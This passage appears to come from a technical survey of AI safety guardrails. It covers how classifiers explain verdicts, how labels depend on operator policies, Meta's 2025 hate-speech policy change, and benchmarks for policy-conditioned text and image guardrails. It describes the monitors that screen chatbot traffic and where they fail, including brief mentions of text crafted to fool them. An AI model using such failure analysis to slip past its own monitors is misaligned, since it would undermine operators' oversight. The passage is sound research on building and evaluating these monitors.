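| Self-harm | Unsafe | Classifiers' probability | Obeys the rule | *F* |
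|---|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.32 | yes | 2.36 |
| true | false | 0.48 | no | 0.48 |
| false | true | 0.08 | yes | 0.59 |
| false | false | 0.12 | yes | 0.89 |

The score is (2.36 + 0.59) / 4.32, or 0.68. Without the rule it would be 0.40, so at a threshold of 0.5 the rule changed the verdict. An auditor can repeat this calculation by hand, so this step needs no faithfulness test. In Kang and Li's own example, the rules raise the score from 0.48 to 0.63.

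The rules also improved accuracy. Kang and Li measured AUPRC, which summarises precision across all levels of recall and is 1 for a perfect ranking. The average over six benchmarks was 0.816 when they took the highest score from the same classifiers and 0.869 when they used the rules. The rules raised the share of jailbreak prompts flagged at a threshold of 0.5 from 75% to 99%, but this comparison is less informative because every prompt in the test was harmful. A rule of the form "this category implies unsafe" with a positive weight can only raise the score, so it will also raise the scores of some harmless messages.

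The explanation shows that a self-harm score of 0.8 made the message unsafe, but not why the score was 0.8. That number comes from an ordinary classifier that may have reacted to one word. A large weight also doesn't mean that the operator considers the rule important, because Kang and Li found that the learned weights mostly follow how strongly the categories are correlated. People must also write the rules. Each new category doubles the number of combinations, so Kang and Li built a faster version that handles groups of related categories in turn. It takes 6% of the time and is almost as accurate.

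### Citing the clause

An operator can also number the clauses of its policy and require the guardrail to return a number with every unsafe verdict. Llama Guard 4's category codes are a basic version of this. A more useful version works in three steps:

1. The guardrail returns the clause number and copies the passage that breaches the clause.
2. Ordinary software checks that the clause exists and that the passage appears word for word in the message.
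3. The software inserts the clause's official text and the passage into the notice to the user.

Of the four methods, this one fits Article 17 most directly, because Article 17 requires a statement that refers to the contract term and explains the breach. A clause number alone provides only the reference, though it also tells a moderator what to check, which a list of marked words doesn't.

The software can catch an invented clause or quotation, but it can't check whether the clause applies to the message. A policy with a broad clause such as "other harmful content" gives the guardrail something to cite for almost any verdict. Operators can test for this by having people choose clauses for a sample of blocked messages and counting how often the guardrail cited the same ones. Even a high match rate wouldn't show that the cited clause caused the verdict.

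### Do people catch more errors with an explanation?

No study yet seems to show that any of the four methods helps people judge whether a verdict is wrong. Islam and Surdeanu compared word markings but didn't test whether LEG's marked words help a moderator judge an appeal. Kang and Li measured verdicts, speed and resistance to jailbreaks. Liu and colleagues had people rate explanations but didn't have them look for wrong verdicts.

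Explanations could also make moderators less accurate. Suppose moderators review appeals of 100 blocked messages, 40 of them harmless and blocked by mistake. Without explanations, they release 28 of the harmless messages and 6 of the harmful ones, judging 82 messages correctly. With explanations, they release 20 harmless messages and 2 harmful ones, judging 78 correctly. They would release fewer harmful messages and probably feel more confident, but eight more people would wrongly lose their appeals.

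The effect of marking words may well depend on the kind of error. A mark on "kill" in the Python question exposes the mistake, but a mark on "boxes of antibiotics" in a pharmacist's question about storage could make an innocent message look suspicious. A trial would therefore need to include many wrong verdicts of different kinds and count mistaken and correct blocks separately.

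## Why is there no single fixed definition of unsafe content?

Whether a message is unsafe depends on both its content and the policy applied to it. A question about which wine goes with chicken is fine for a supermarket's chatbot but breaks the rules of a school that bans all discussion of alcohol. The correct verdict is therefore *y* = *f*(*x*, *P*), where *x* is the content and *P* is the policy. Most public safety datasets contain only *x* and *y*. A guardrail trained on them learns the policy behind the labels, but its operator may not know exactly what that policy is.

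### Four lists and two messages

Berlin and Swanda (2026) print several developers' category definitions side by side in *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation*. The table applies three of these definitions, and the list in the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, to two mild messages.

| Policy | Post calling chess players worthless idiots | Question about which wine goes with chicken |
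|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's moderation service | Unsafe (harassment) | Safe |
| Llama Guard 3 | Safe (hate covers only traits such as race or religion) | Safe |
| NVIDIA's Aegis | Unclear | Unsafe (helps people consume alcohol) |
| Qwen3Guard | Unsafe or controversial (insults) | Safe |

These verdicts come from reading the lists literally, and the models may answer differently. OpenAI's definition uses chess players as its example of a group that can suffer harassment but not hate speech. The Aegis definition first limits hate to sensitive characteristics and then adds insults and "distasteful" content, so two careful readers could disagree about the chess post.

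To measure how much definitions affect labels, Berlin and Swanda had GPT-5.4 label 392 conversations from HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, under six definitions of each category. They compared the six sets of labels with each other and with human labels. For hate speech, any two sets differed on 3 to 20 conversations per 1,000. For non-violent crime, they differed on 209 to 587 per 1,000, because a short definition leaves it unclear whether piracy, for example, counts. The differences would be much smaller in ordinary traffic, most of which is harmless under every definition.

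Differences in policy can also reverse the ranking of two guardrails. On Aegis prompts, WildGuard has an F1 of 89.4 and ShieldGemma 27B has 69.0. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, which has more permissive labels, WildGuard scores 72.1 and ShieldGemma 80.5. The Qwen team suspects that some benchmarks label borderline prompts as safe because the protected model can still answer them safely, while others label them as unsafe so that they never reach the model.

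### Rules from real policies

If labels depend on policies, a benchmark should start from policies that somebody actually enforces. Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *POLY-GUARD*, built one this way for eight domains: social media, human resources, finance, law, education, code generation, cybersecurity and general regulation. (It has no connection with PolyGuard, the multilingual guardrail.)

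1. A software agent collected more than 150 policy documents, including platform rules, bar association guidance and the EU's AI Act.
2. Language models extracted the prohibited actions, split compound rules, merged duplicates and grouped the rest. This produced over 1,000 rules in more than 400 categories.
3. A model with few safety restrictions wrote items that break each rule.
4. A model then edited each unsafe item as little as possible to make its purpose harmless, which gave it a safe twin on the same subject.

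Kang and colleagues tested 19 guardrails on the resulting set of more than 100,000 items. The table gives F1 scores out of 100 for six of the guardrails.

| Guardrail | Messaging platforms | Finance | Law | Code | Cybersecurity | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 71.1 | 90.4 | 80.2 | 63.8 | 85.0 | 67.9 |
| WildGuard | 76.0 | 86.5 | 76.4 | 55.0 | 80.2 | 56.6 |
| GPT-4o as a guardrail | 76.8 | 85.9 | 71.0 | 49.0 | 83.9 | 50.8 |
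| Llama Guard 4 | 62.1 | 58.5 | 56.6 | 39.0 | 83.5 | 5.3 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 38.7 | 1.9 | 2.8 | 25.3 | 51.3 | 11.7 |
| Azure Content Safety | 20.2 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 3.3 | 2.5 |

Llama Guard 4's F1 score ranges from 5.3 to 83.5 depending on the domain. About half the items are unsafe, so a guardrail that flagged everything would score about 66.7. None of the 19 guardrails beat that on code, and only Granite Guardian 3B beat it on the EU AI Act. Results also vary within a domain. On Instagram's rules, the average F1 across all the guardrails was 71.5 for hate speech and 27.3 for misrepresenting one's identity.

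A low score on Poly-Guard doesn't always mean a guardrail works badly. The AI Act prohibits practices such as subliminal manipulation, which has no category of its own in Llama Guard 4's list, so Llama Guard 4 may be following its own policy correctly when it passes such a request. In the legal domain, its recall (65.8) is higher than its F1 (56.6), a sign of many false alarms. Its categories include specialised legal advice, which may be why it flags harmless legal questions. Poly-Guard's scores don't distinguish these policy differences from failures to understand legal or financial language. Language models also wrote all the items, so some labels are probably wrong.

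### When a company changes its rules

On 7 January 2025, Meta renamed its hate speech policy and removed many of its restrictions. Fortune (2025) reported that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, called the restrictions on topics like immigration and gender "out of touch with mainstream discourse". The change log on Meta's *Hateful Conduct* page marks deleted and added text, so anyone can compare how the old and new rules treat a given post.

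| Post | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Compares an ethnic group to insects | Not allowed | Not allowed |
| Denies that a protected group exists | Not allowed | Rule deleted |
| States "I don't like" a religious group | Not allowed | Rule deleted |
| Calls gay people mentally ill | Not allowed | Allowed |
| Blames an ethnic group for spreading the coronavirus | Not allowed | Rule deleted |

The change also applied to old posts. *Gender Identity Debate Videos* (2025), a decision by the Oversight Board, which reviews Meta's moderation, explains that Meta applies updated rules to everything on its platforms, regardless of when it was posted. A post from 2023 could therefore violate the rules on 6 January and be acceptable two days later.

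Even before the change, Meta's public rules didn't fully match the ones it enforced. Its unpublished guidance already let users call for excluding people from sports on the basis of gender, although the public policy made an exception only for health and support groups. Anyone who applied the public policy to such posts in 2024 would have mislabelled some of them.

The number of posts the revision affected is unknown. The Oversight Board's *Wide-Ranging Decisions Protect Speech and Address Harms* summarises the first 11 decisions after the change, and none of their outcomes depended on the revision.

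Rules also tighten, sometimes to close a gap in the first version. Berlin and Swanda, who work at Cisco, describe a harassment policy that didn't count political criticism of public figures as harassment, so it let through requests to invent defamatory stories about named politicians. Human annotators unanimously labeled most of these requests harassment. The published error rates are consistent with a test with 40 harassing conversations, of which the first version caught 14 and a later one 21. At least seven of the same conversations therefore got a different label under the later version.

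### What happens to a fixed-policy guardrail

A rule change, or policy shift, changes some correct verdicts while the inputs stay the same. Suppose an operator has 100,000 labelled posts, 10,000 of them unsafe, and a guardrail that reproduces the labels perfectly. The operator then drops a rule that accounted for 2,000 of the unsafe posts. The guardrail still flags 10,000 posts, but only 8,000 of them break a rule, so its precision falls from 100% to 80%. If the operator instead adds a rule that 2,000 previously safe posts break, the guardrail misses those posts and its recall falls from 100% to 83%.

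The old test set would show neither drop, because its labels are now wrong in the same places as the guardrail. Monitoring the inputs and outputs wouldn't help either, because the posts have the same length, vocabulary and subjects as before, and the guardrail gives them the same scores and flags the same share. Only new labels or user complaints would reveal the drops.

A dataset's labels are easier to update when a rule is dropped than when one is added. After a rule is dropped, annotators need to recheck only the posts that broke it, if the dataset records which rule each post broke. If it records only "unsafe", they must recheck all 10,000 unsafe posts. A new rule could apply to any of the 90,000 posts labelled safe, so annotators must recheck all of those.

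### Disagreement without a rule change

People also give different verdicts under the same rules. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) attribute this to mistakes in the task, ambiguous rules and differences in values. They studied 350 chatbot conversations, each rated by 123 people, and fitted a simple set of rules to each person's ratings. Some people had misunderstood the task and marked a conversation unsafe because the user was offensive, although the instructions asked only about the chatbot's reply. Others marked replies unsafe for changing the subject instead of objecting, which the instructions didn't settle. When a chatbot suggested tea for a cough, annotators with a college education tended to call it unsafe and those without one tended to call it safe.

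How often trained people disagree depends mostly on the difficulty of the items:

- In *CourtGuard* (2026), annotators applied one written policy to 850 replies and agreed unanimously on 87.7% of them on average. The figure was 100% for the easiest group and 64% for the hardest.
- Zhao and colleagues showed annotators the exact rule for each item. Individual annotators matched the official label on 88.1% of plain requests but only 72.6% of replies written to be close to the limit.
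- *Paved with True Intents* (2026) used prompts that a strong guardrail had misjudged. Agreement between annotators was only moderate, with a kappa of 0.55.

More detailed rules help only if people follow them. Berlin and Swanda gave annotators long policies, one over 300 lines. When three annotators used the policy on non-violent crime to judge the user's intent in all 392 HarmBench conversations, they disagreed on 30% of them. Much of this was probably error. The policy lists piracy as a crime, but three out of four annotators did not flag a request for a free copy of a copyrighted film, and there were about 100 similar cases. Three language models given the same policy disagreed on only 8%, though models can also agree because they share the same bias.

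The Oversight Board's decision covered two posts that questioned transgender people's access to women's bathrooms and sports. All the members agreed that the new policy allowed the posts. The majority thought the old policy had allowed them too, but a minority disagreed, so only in the minority's view did the correct label change on 7 January.

An operator can separate the effect of a rule change from disagreement between annotators by having the same people label the same items under the old and new rules. With new annotators, their disagreements with the original ones would hide a small change. If three people are unanimous on 87.7% of items, two of them will disagree on about 8% on average, or 82 items in 1,000, which would hide a rule change that affects 20. It would also help to look first at the items the changed rule covers, where nearly all the real changes should be.

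### A shared minimum or local rules?

Some rules could be the same everywhere. Almost every policy prohibits sexual content involving children and help with terrorism, and a company without policy staff shouldn't have to write those rules itself. Shared rules would also let researchers compare guardrails fairly and reuse labelled data, and they may be easier to enforce. When Kang and colleagues added text designed to fool guardrails, it worked less often on practices that the EU AI Act bans outright than on less strictly regulated ones. They think this is because the banned categories have clearer meanings.

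The argument for local rules is that most policies need much more than this minimum, and the additions conflict. A bank needs rules on insider trading that a game doesn't. The same rule can also call for different actions. Berlin and Swanda note that a consumer chatbot may only need to block harassing replies, while an employer may want to log every request for them, including those the model refused. Laws also differ between countries. Meta lets EU users request the removal of posts that are illegal in their country even if its global policy allows them. A minimum written by a few companies would also reflect their assumptions. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that most of their source policies come from Western institutions and global platforms.

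The two positions are compatible if the minimum is small. Deciding what goes into it is hard, because people can accept a category name while disagreeing about what it covers. "Hate speech" is on nearly every list, yet Meta substantially changed its definition of the term in one day. A sensible minimum would therefore list specific prohibited acts, and operators could add to the list but not remove anything from it.

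*OpenGuardrails* (2025) describes a platform on which each request can specify which categories count as unsafe, so a hospital can allow a subject that a school blocks. The same setting could let an operator switch off a category that should be blocked everywhere. Operators can also choose only from existing categories, so a school that wants to ban all discussion of alcohol may not find a category for it.

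## Can a text guardrail apply a policy it was not trained on?

A policy-conditioned guardrail receives a written policy with every message and is meant to judge the content by that policy. For example, a school could use one to ban all discussion of alcohol. If the school later decides to allow chemistry questions about fermentation, it can edit the policy text, and the new rule applies from the next message.

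Companies also want to enforce rules that have little to do with harm in the usual sense. *DynaGuard* (Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues, 2025) mentions Air Canada, which was legally responsible for refunds its chatbot had offered by mistake. Standard lists of harm categories do not cover unauthorised refunds.

Guardrails of this type work fairly well when the policy is short and its rules are independent, but much worse when one rule changes the effect of another.

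### From a written rule to a verdict

OpenAI's *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* describes the procedure for its own model:

1. The operator writes a policy with four parts: instructions, definitions of key terms, criteria for what does and doesn't violate the policy, and a few short examples near the borderline.
2. The software puts the policy in the system message, the part of the prompt reserved for the operator, and the content in the user message.
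3. The model writes its reasoning in a separate channel, then gives an answer in the format that the instructions specify.
4. The software reads the answer and blocks the content or lets it through.

If a pupil asks how wine ferments, the guardrail might return a 1 for "violation", the number of the alcohol rule and a one-sentence reason.

The guide advises operators to avoid words like "generally" and to specify which rule takes precedence when two conflict. In early tests, policies of 400 to 600 tokens worked best, although the model could handle about 10,000. Adding more policies to the same prompt reduced accuracy by a small but meaningful amount.

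A guardrail can receive a policy and still largely fail to apply it. Llama Guard 3 accepts custom categories, so Hoover and colleagues gave it each test policy as a category called "Policy Violations". It scored an F1 of 13.1 out of 100, compared with 20.9 for WildGuard and 60.7 for Qwen3-8B, a general model with no guardrail training.

### Training on rules instead of categories

DynaGuard is a family of Qwen3 models, with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters, that Hoover and colleagues trained to check conversations against written rules. They wrote about 500 rules by hand, used language models to expand them to 5,000, and combined these into 40,000 policies. Language models then wrote conversations in which a chatbot follows or breaks a policy. GPT-4o labelled each conversation one rule at a time, because general models judge single rules best. DynaGuard instead gets the whole policy and decides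 whether the chatbot broke any of its rules.

For a list of rules *r*, a conversation *x* and a correct verdict *y*, the basic training loss is

*L* = −log *P*(*y* | *r*, *x*)

A fixed-policy guardrail can use the same loss without *r*. A model trained with *r* can't do well by learning one list of categories, because *r* changes from example to example. Half of the training data came from ordinary safety datasets, which the researchers converted into simple policies such as "Do not print harmful content".

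The test set, DynaBench, has 543 conversations, and none of its rules occur in the training set. Its policies average 14 rules and contain up to 91. Some rules require counting, such as connecting users to a human agent only after they have written "representative" four times. DynaGuard 8B reached an F1 of 73.1 on DynaBench, compared with 70.1 for GPT-4o-mini. On ordinary safety benchmarks, DynaGuard 8B did about as well as WildGuard.

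Most of the gain comes from training on varied rules. Qwen3-4B scored 26.7 on DynaBench before training, 33.3 after training only on safety datasets, and 75.4 after training only on DynaBench's training data. The test rules were new, but people and models wrote both the training and test rules for the same kinds of business, so this is a fairly easy test of transfer.

OpenAI instead trained gpt-oss-safeguard with reinforcement learning on policy-labelling tasks, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts. *Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* reports an internal test in which the model receives several policies at once and must classify the content correctly under all of them. The larger version got 46.3% of cases right and the smaller one 43.6%, while the gpt-oss models they were built from got about 32%. OpenAI's internal Safety Reasoner got 52.2%. The training helped, but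 even the best of these models made at least one mistake in nearly half the cases.

### When one rule waives another

Real policies contain exceptions. Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *SafePyramid*, built a benchmark to test whether guardrails can follow them. It pairs 1,000 conversations with 3,000 policies in ten areas, such as privacy, fraud and defamation. The guardrail must return the exact set of rules that the chatbot broke. Each conversation comes with three policies of increasing difficulty:

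- **Single rules:** about 16 rules that the guardrail can check one by one. About half concern the topic of the conversation but have no bearing on what the chatbot did.
- **Linked rules:** the same rules plus exceptions, which waive a rule, and conditions, which make one stricter, for about 29 in total.
- **Invented framework:** about 33 rules in fictional terminology that the policy defines, so that the model can't rely on familiar ideas of harm.

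In one conversation, the founder of a smart-home company in the fictional country of Euralia wants to store customers' voice recordings without asking for consent each time. The guardrail has to work out whether the chatbot broke rule 12:

1. Rule 12 forbids the chatbot to offer anonymisation methods as a way to avoid asking for consent.
2. The founder asks for such methods, and the chatbot suggests distorting the voices and removing metadata. Taken alone, rule 12 is broken.
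3. Rule 19 waives rule 12 if the conversation has named a strict privacy law and the user then asks about anonymisation. The chatbot named the Euralia Privacy Act in its first reply, so the exception applies.
4. Rule 19 also imposes a new duty. The chatbot must warn that anonymisation may not replace consent, and it did.
5. The correct answer therefore contains neither rule 12 nor rule 19.

A condition has the opposite effect. Rule 7 requires any code sample to come with advice to consult a professional, and the chatbot gave that advice. But because the founder had mentioned a tight deadline, rule 24 also required a warning about legal penalties. The chatbot didn't give one, so rule 7 counts as broken. Across the whole conversation, the broken rules change from 3, 4, 8, 9, 12 and 17 to 4, 7, 8, 9, 13, 18 and 20.

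### Why exact match is so harsh

If a guardrail finds all seven broken rules but also wrongly reports rule 12, it scores zero for this conversation, because exact match gives no credit for a nearly correct set. Its safe-or-unsafe verdict would still be right. The average SafePyramid conversation breaks five to seven rules, so a guardrail that called every conversation unsafe would probably score close to 100% on a plain safe-or-unsafe test.

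Small error rates also add up over a long list of rules. If a guardrail judged each rule correctly 96% of the time, and its errors were independent, it would get all 16 rules right in 52% of cases and all 29 right in 31%.

The table shows the percentage of cases in which each model returned exactly the right set. Some models received the whole policy at once. Others judged one rule at a time, along with the clauses that affect it, and the software combined the answers.

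| Model | Policy supplied | Single rules | Linked rules | Invented framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Whole | 54.0 | 35.3 | 12.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | One rule at a time | 47.8 | 51.5 | 12.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Whole | 58.1 | 30.4 | 13.7 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | Whole | 38.6 | 2.0 | 0.2 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | One rule at a time | 46.5 | 42.3 | 8.0 |
| DynaGuard 8B | One rule at a time | 6.5 | 0.0 | 0.1 |

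GPT-5.5's score on single rules corresponds to about 96.2% accuracy per rule. At that rate, it would score 33% on the longer list of linked rules, close to its actual 35.3%, so the length of the list could explain the whole drop. Length can't explain the result for the invented framework, where GPT-5.5 would score 28% at the same rate but actually scored 12.9%. The calculation is rough because errors probably cluster in difficult conversations.

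gpt-oss-safeguard does far better with linked rules when it judges them one at a time, so handling the full list seems to be its main difficulty. The linked policies are also at least 1,200 tokens long, twice the length that OpenAI recommends. Splitting the policy helps, but it takes about 29 requests per conversation, and someone must first work out which clauses belong together.

Zhang and colleagues also examined individual mistakes and found that GPT-5.5 sometimes matched a keyword without checking the context. For example, it treated a statement that the chatbot had attributed to someone else as the chatbot's own. With linked rules, models often applied an exception because one phrase fitted it, even though the rest of the conversation ruled that exception out.

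Some of the apparent errors may be mistakes in the labels. Language models wrote and checked the benchmark, and experts agreed with the labels in over 90% of a reviewed sample. If even 1% of the rule labels were wrong, a flawless guardrail would match only about 72% of the 33-rule answers. Some labels are also debatable. Rule 20, for example, requires a warning that a boss's authorisation needs independent legal verification. The chatbot replied that such claims "need verification", but the label counts the rule as broken. The study has no human baseline to show how trained moderators would score. There also seem to be no public scores for newer models, so the table may understate what the best ones can do.

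### Does the verdict depend on the rule?

A guardrail can return the right verdict for a reason unrelated to the policy. If a school's guardrail flags a question about wine because such questions usually broke a rule in training, it will keep flagging them after the school drops the rule. Li, Zhao and Xiao (2026), in *LPG*, tested for this by deleting only the rules that a conversation broke, which changes the correct verdict to safe.

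Qwen3-4B changed its verdict to safe in 64% of cases, or 82% when it reasoned before answering. DynaGuard 8B did so in only 36%. With the entire policy removed, though, all three models called nearly everything safe. DynaGuard therefore responds to the policy, but often not to the particular rule that matters. Its training may have encouraged this, because the converted safety datasets paired harmful content with rules against it, which gave the model little practice with similar content under a policy that allowed it.

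The deletion rates are a little hard to compare because a guardrail that misses most violations has fewer verdicts to change, and the paper doesn't specify whether the rate counts only conversations that the guardrail flagged when given the full policy.

In another test, Li and colleagues changed the order of the rules, which should not matter when the rules are independent. DynaGuard 8B's accuracy fell 7.4 points, from 81.7% to 74.2%. Qwen3-4B lost 2.8 points without reasoning and gained 0.4 with it.

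The large standard deviations that Li and colleagues emphasise for verdict consistency add no information beyond the averages. For a yes-or-no measure, the standard deviation follows from the average, and the published figures fit that formula. DynaGuard gave the same verdict in every order for 87% of the examples, compared with 80% for Qwen3-4B without reasoning. Although DynaGuard was steadier, it lost more accuracy. At least three-quarters of its changes must have turned a correct verdict into a wrong one, which suggests that the original order contained a clue to the answer.

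### A rival that reasons without words

Li and colleagues ran these tests to motivate their own guardrail, LPG, so their choice of tests may favour it. LPG is a fine-tuned Qwen3-4B. Like RealGuard, it reasons by feeding its internal state back in as the next input. It takes four such steps to analyse the user's intent and six to find the relevant rules, then writes a verdict such as "unsafe, policy 3".

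The training data come from a larger model, which receives the correct verdict and writes out its reasoning in full. Four losses are combined:

*L* = 2*L*(verdict) + 10*L*(match) + *L*(text) + 0.5*L*(summary)

The verdict loss trains LPG to give the right answer and rule numbers. The match loss brings LPG's internal state just before the verdict closer to the state it would have after reading the full written reasoning. The text loss preserves its ability to reason in words, and the summary loss trains it so that a short summary of the reasoning can be reconstructed from the wordless steps. Without the part of the match loss that applies at the verdict, accuracy fell by almost 20 points. Li and colleagues gave nearly every training example a different list of rules, in random order, so that a rule's position would give no clue to the answer.

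LPG averages 84.5% accuracy on two benchmarks, compared with 76.7% for DynaGuard 8B. Almost all of this lead comes from GuardSet-X, where LPG scores 96.9%. LPG, unlike DynaGuard, was trained on other examples from GuardSet-X.

The other benchmark is an altered version of DynaBench, with half of the rule lists shuffled and the violated rules deleted in 30% of the unsafe cases. LPG scores 72.2% on it and DynaGuard 8B scores 71.8%, a difference of about two conversations. The comparison with DynaGuard 4B is better evidence for LPG. DynaGuard 4B's accuracy fell from 71.8% on the original DynaBench to 59.5% on the altered version, while LPG's fell only from 73.9% to 72.2%.

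LPG's stability may reduce its recall. It caught about 110 violations on the original DynaBench, judging from its accuracy and F1, while DynaGuard 4B caught about 180. LPG made up for this with about 80 fewer false alarms. Li and colleagues don't report separate results for LPG on the deletion and shuffling tests, which would check their claim most directly.

### Retrieving the clauses and debating them

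The system in *CourtGuard* needs no training on policies and can use different language models. It splits the policy documents into passages and retrieves those most similar to the content. One instance of a language model then argues that the content breaks the policy, and another defends the content. After two rounds, a third instance acts as judge and scores the regulatory threat and the practical threat from 1 to 3 each. A total of up to 3 means safe, 4 means borderline, and 5 or 6 means unsafe.

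In a test of policy change, Wikipedia's rules on vandalism replaced the safety documents. The system classified 90 of 100 edits correctly. This is encouraging, but the sample is small, and the underlying models had probably learned a lot about Wikipedia's rules in training. A new company's internal rules would be a stricter test.

The scoring also works poorly for policies that ban harmless things. The wine question might score 3 for breaking the school's rule but only 1 for practical threat, for a borderline total of 4. It can't reach "unsafe" unless the judge also finds some practical danger. Retrieval may also miss an exception that is worded differently from the content, leaving it out of the debate.

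### Is reasoning worth the wait?

For short labelling tasks, Na found that an encoder such as LeanGuard could match a guardrail that writes rationales. Reasoning helped more in tests with supplied policies, especially complicated ones. The table compares the same model with less and more reasoning. For GPT-5.5, it compares the "low" and "xhigh" (extra-high) effort settings, using a softer version of exact match that allows a few wrong rules.

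| Model and test | Measure | Less reasoning | More reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B, DynaBench | F1 | 72.5 | 73.1 |
| AdaGuard, policies absent from training | F1 | 86.6 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3-4B, broken rule deleted | Verdicts that become safe | 64% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, linked rules | Rule matching rate | 51.3 | 56.8 |
| GPT-5.5, invented framework | Rule matching rate | 18.4 | 32.9 |

Reasoning may also help a guardrail apply kinds of policy it was not trained on. Hoover and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on DynaBench data alone, with and without rationales. The two versions did equally well on DynaBench, but the version with rationales scored 68.0 on WildGuard's test set, which covers ordinary harms, while the other scored 53.2. The version with rationales also had extra reinforcement learning, so the rationales may not explain all of the difference.

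Reasoning slows a guardrail down. In tests by Li and colleagues, Qwen3-4B took about a quarter of a second without reasoning and more than eight seconds with it, while LPG took about three-quarters of a second. On the altered DynaBench, LPG's ten wordless steps added about four points of accuracy compared with none. Written reasoning added one more point but took nearly five times as long.

*ADAGUARD* (Kazemi Rad, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the bank Capital One that returns a separate verdict for each policy. The model first rates each policy as easy or hard for the given input, then writes a rationale only for the hard ones. During training, the researchers compare its verdict after reasoning with the verdict it gives without reasoning. The model receives 1.5 points if reasoning corrected a mistake and loses 1.25 if reasoning introduced one. It receives only 0.8 to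 1 if both verdicts were right, so needless reasoning brings no bonus.

In this selective mode, AdaGuard matched the F1 of its always-reasoning mode, 88.2, and took 7.5 seconds instead of 11.6. Reasoning still introduced errors. Near the end of training, it corrected about 23% of the verdicts it was used on and changed about 17% from right to wrong. The test is also an imperfect measure of how well a guardrail follows a given policy. WildGuard, which applies its own fixed categories, scored 77.5 on it, so many of the violations must be things that most guardrails would flag anyway.

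More reasoning isn't always better. In the same tests, the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard scored 86.7 at low effort in 8 seconds, 86.6 at medium effort in 22 seconds, and 77.7 at high effort in 63 seconds. Some of the longest rationales may have hit a length limit before the verdict, which would explain the drop, but this is a guess. It makes sense for an operator to start with low effort and raise it only for policies with many exceptions.

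Even eight seconds is a long time to delay a chatbot's reply, so OpenAI sometimes runs its Safety Reasoner in parallel, and the system can still step in if the verdict is unsafe.

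## Does an image guardrail change its verdict when the policy changes?

Take a clinical photograph of a naked body from an anatomy textbook. A medical library should let it through, and a family website may want to block it. Song, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *PolicyShiftGuard*, wrote several policies on nudity, and five of them give this photograph the following verdicts:

| Policy | Exposed genitals or nipples | Verdict |
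|---|---|---|
| Family website | Always blocked | Unsafe |
| Lingerie shop | Always blocked | Unsafe |
| General social media | Blocked unless art, culture or sport | Unsafe |
| Medical reference | Blocked unless medical or educational | Safe |
| Creative community | Blocked unless art, medical or educational | Safe |

A guardrail that recognises nudity perfectly but ignores the policy gives the same verdict in all five rows, so it gets at least two wrong.

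### Scoring pairs of verdicts

Song and colleagues built a benchmark, PolicyShiftBench, from 28 such policies in seven categories, including nudity, violence, privacy and brand safety. It has 2,000 cases but only 265 images, because each image appears under about seven or eight combinations of policies. The guardrail receives one policy from each category, and the correct verdict is unsafe if any of the seven blocks the image. The labels come from a three-step procedure:

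1. Three vision-language models answer yes-or-no questions about the image, such as whether genitals are exposed and whether the context is medical. There are 53 of these attributes.
2. The majority answer becomes the value of each attribute. All three models agreed on 97.5% of the answers.
3. Software applies each policy as a logical rule. The medical policy, for example, blocks an image if genitals are exposed and the context is not medical.

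Anyone can trace a label back to an attribute and a rule, but the rule may not match the written policy that the guardrail reads. The social-media policy bans exposed genitals outside art, culture and sport, yet it also lists medical content as allowed. The rule for that policy has no medical exception, so the textbook photograph is labeled unsafe, although a careful reader might allow it. People who judged cases without seeing the labels were right 89% of the time, and people who saw the labels accepted 95% of them.

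The paired score, which Song and colleagues call the Policy Shift Score, groups cases that share an image and a category. Within each group, it finds every pair of cases with opposite correct verdicts and calculates the share of pairs in which the guardrail gets both right. The final score averages these shares over all groups. The five policies above give six such pairs (three unsafe verdicts times two safe ones). A guardrail that wrongly passes the photograph for the lingerie shop and gets the rest right scores four out of six.

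Half the cases in PolicyShiftBench are unsafe, so a guardrail that blocks everything judges half of all cases correctly. Its paired score is zero because it gets the safe case in every pair wrong. Tossing a coin for each case would give a paired score of about 25.

### Most guardrails ignore the policy

The table gives scores out of 100, averaged over two halves of the benchmark with 1,000 cases each. One half uses policies that also appear in PolicyShiftGuard's training data, and the other uses policies held out of training.

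| Guardrail | F1 | Paired score |
|---|---|---|
| Blocks everything | 66.7 | 0 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL 3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| PolicyShiftGuard 7B | 76.9 | 72.1 |

All six existing guardrails in the test had paired scores of 10.5 or lower. Scores that far below random guessing can only come from giving an image the same verdict under most policies. A fixed-policy guardrail such as Llama Guard 4 should do this, so its paired score of 1.6 doesn't mean that it reads images badly. GuardReasoner-VL's F1 is unimpressive compared with the F1 for blocking everything, though it looks respectable on its own.

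Larger general models do better, but size alone doesn't solve the problem. Qwen2.5-VL's paired score rises from 4.8 with 7 billion parameters to 27.4 with 72 billion. Models newer than those in the table may well score higher.

### Training on matched pairs

PolicyShiftGuard starts from Qwen2.5-VL, in sizes of 3 and 7 billion parameters. The first stage of training uses 3,000 examples, each with an image, seven policies and the correct verdict. The order and numbering of the policies change at random, so the model can't learn that, say, the third policy is always about drugs.

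The second stage uses 1,908 matched pairs. Both members of a pair have the same image, but one policy blocks it and the other allows it. Let *s*(block) be the model's score for "unsafe" under the blocking policy and *s*(allow) its score under the permissive one. The pair loss is

*L* = max(0, *m* − [*s*(block) − *s*(allow)])

where *m* is the margin by which the scores should differ. With a margin of 1 and scores of 2.0 and 1.8, the loss is 0.8. A model that ignores the policy gives both cases the same score, so its loss never falls below *m*. The loss only rewards a difference, and two scores of 5 and 3 would satisfy it even if both meant "unsafe". Song and colleagues therefore add losses that reward the correct verdict on each case separately.

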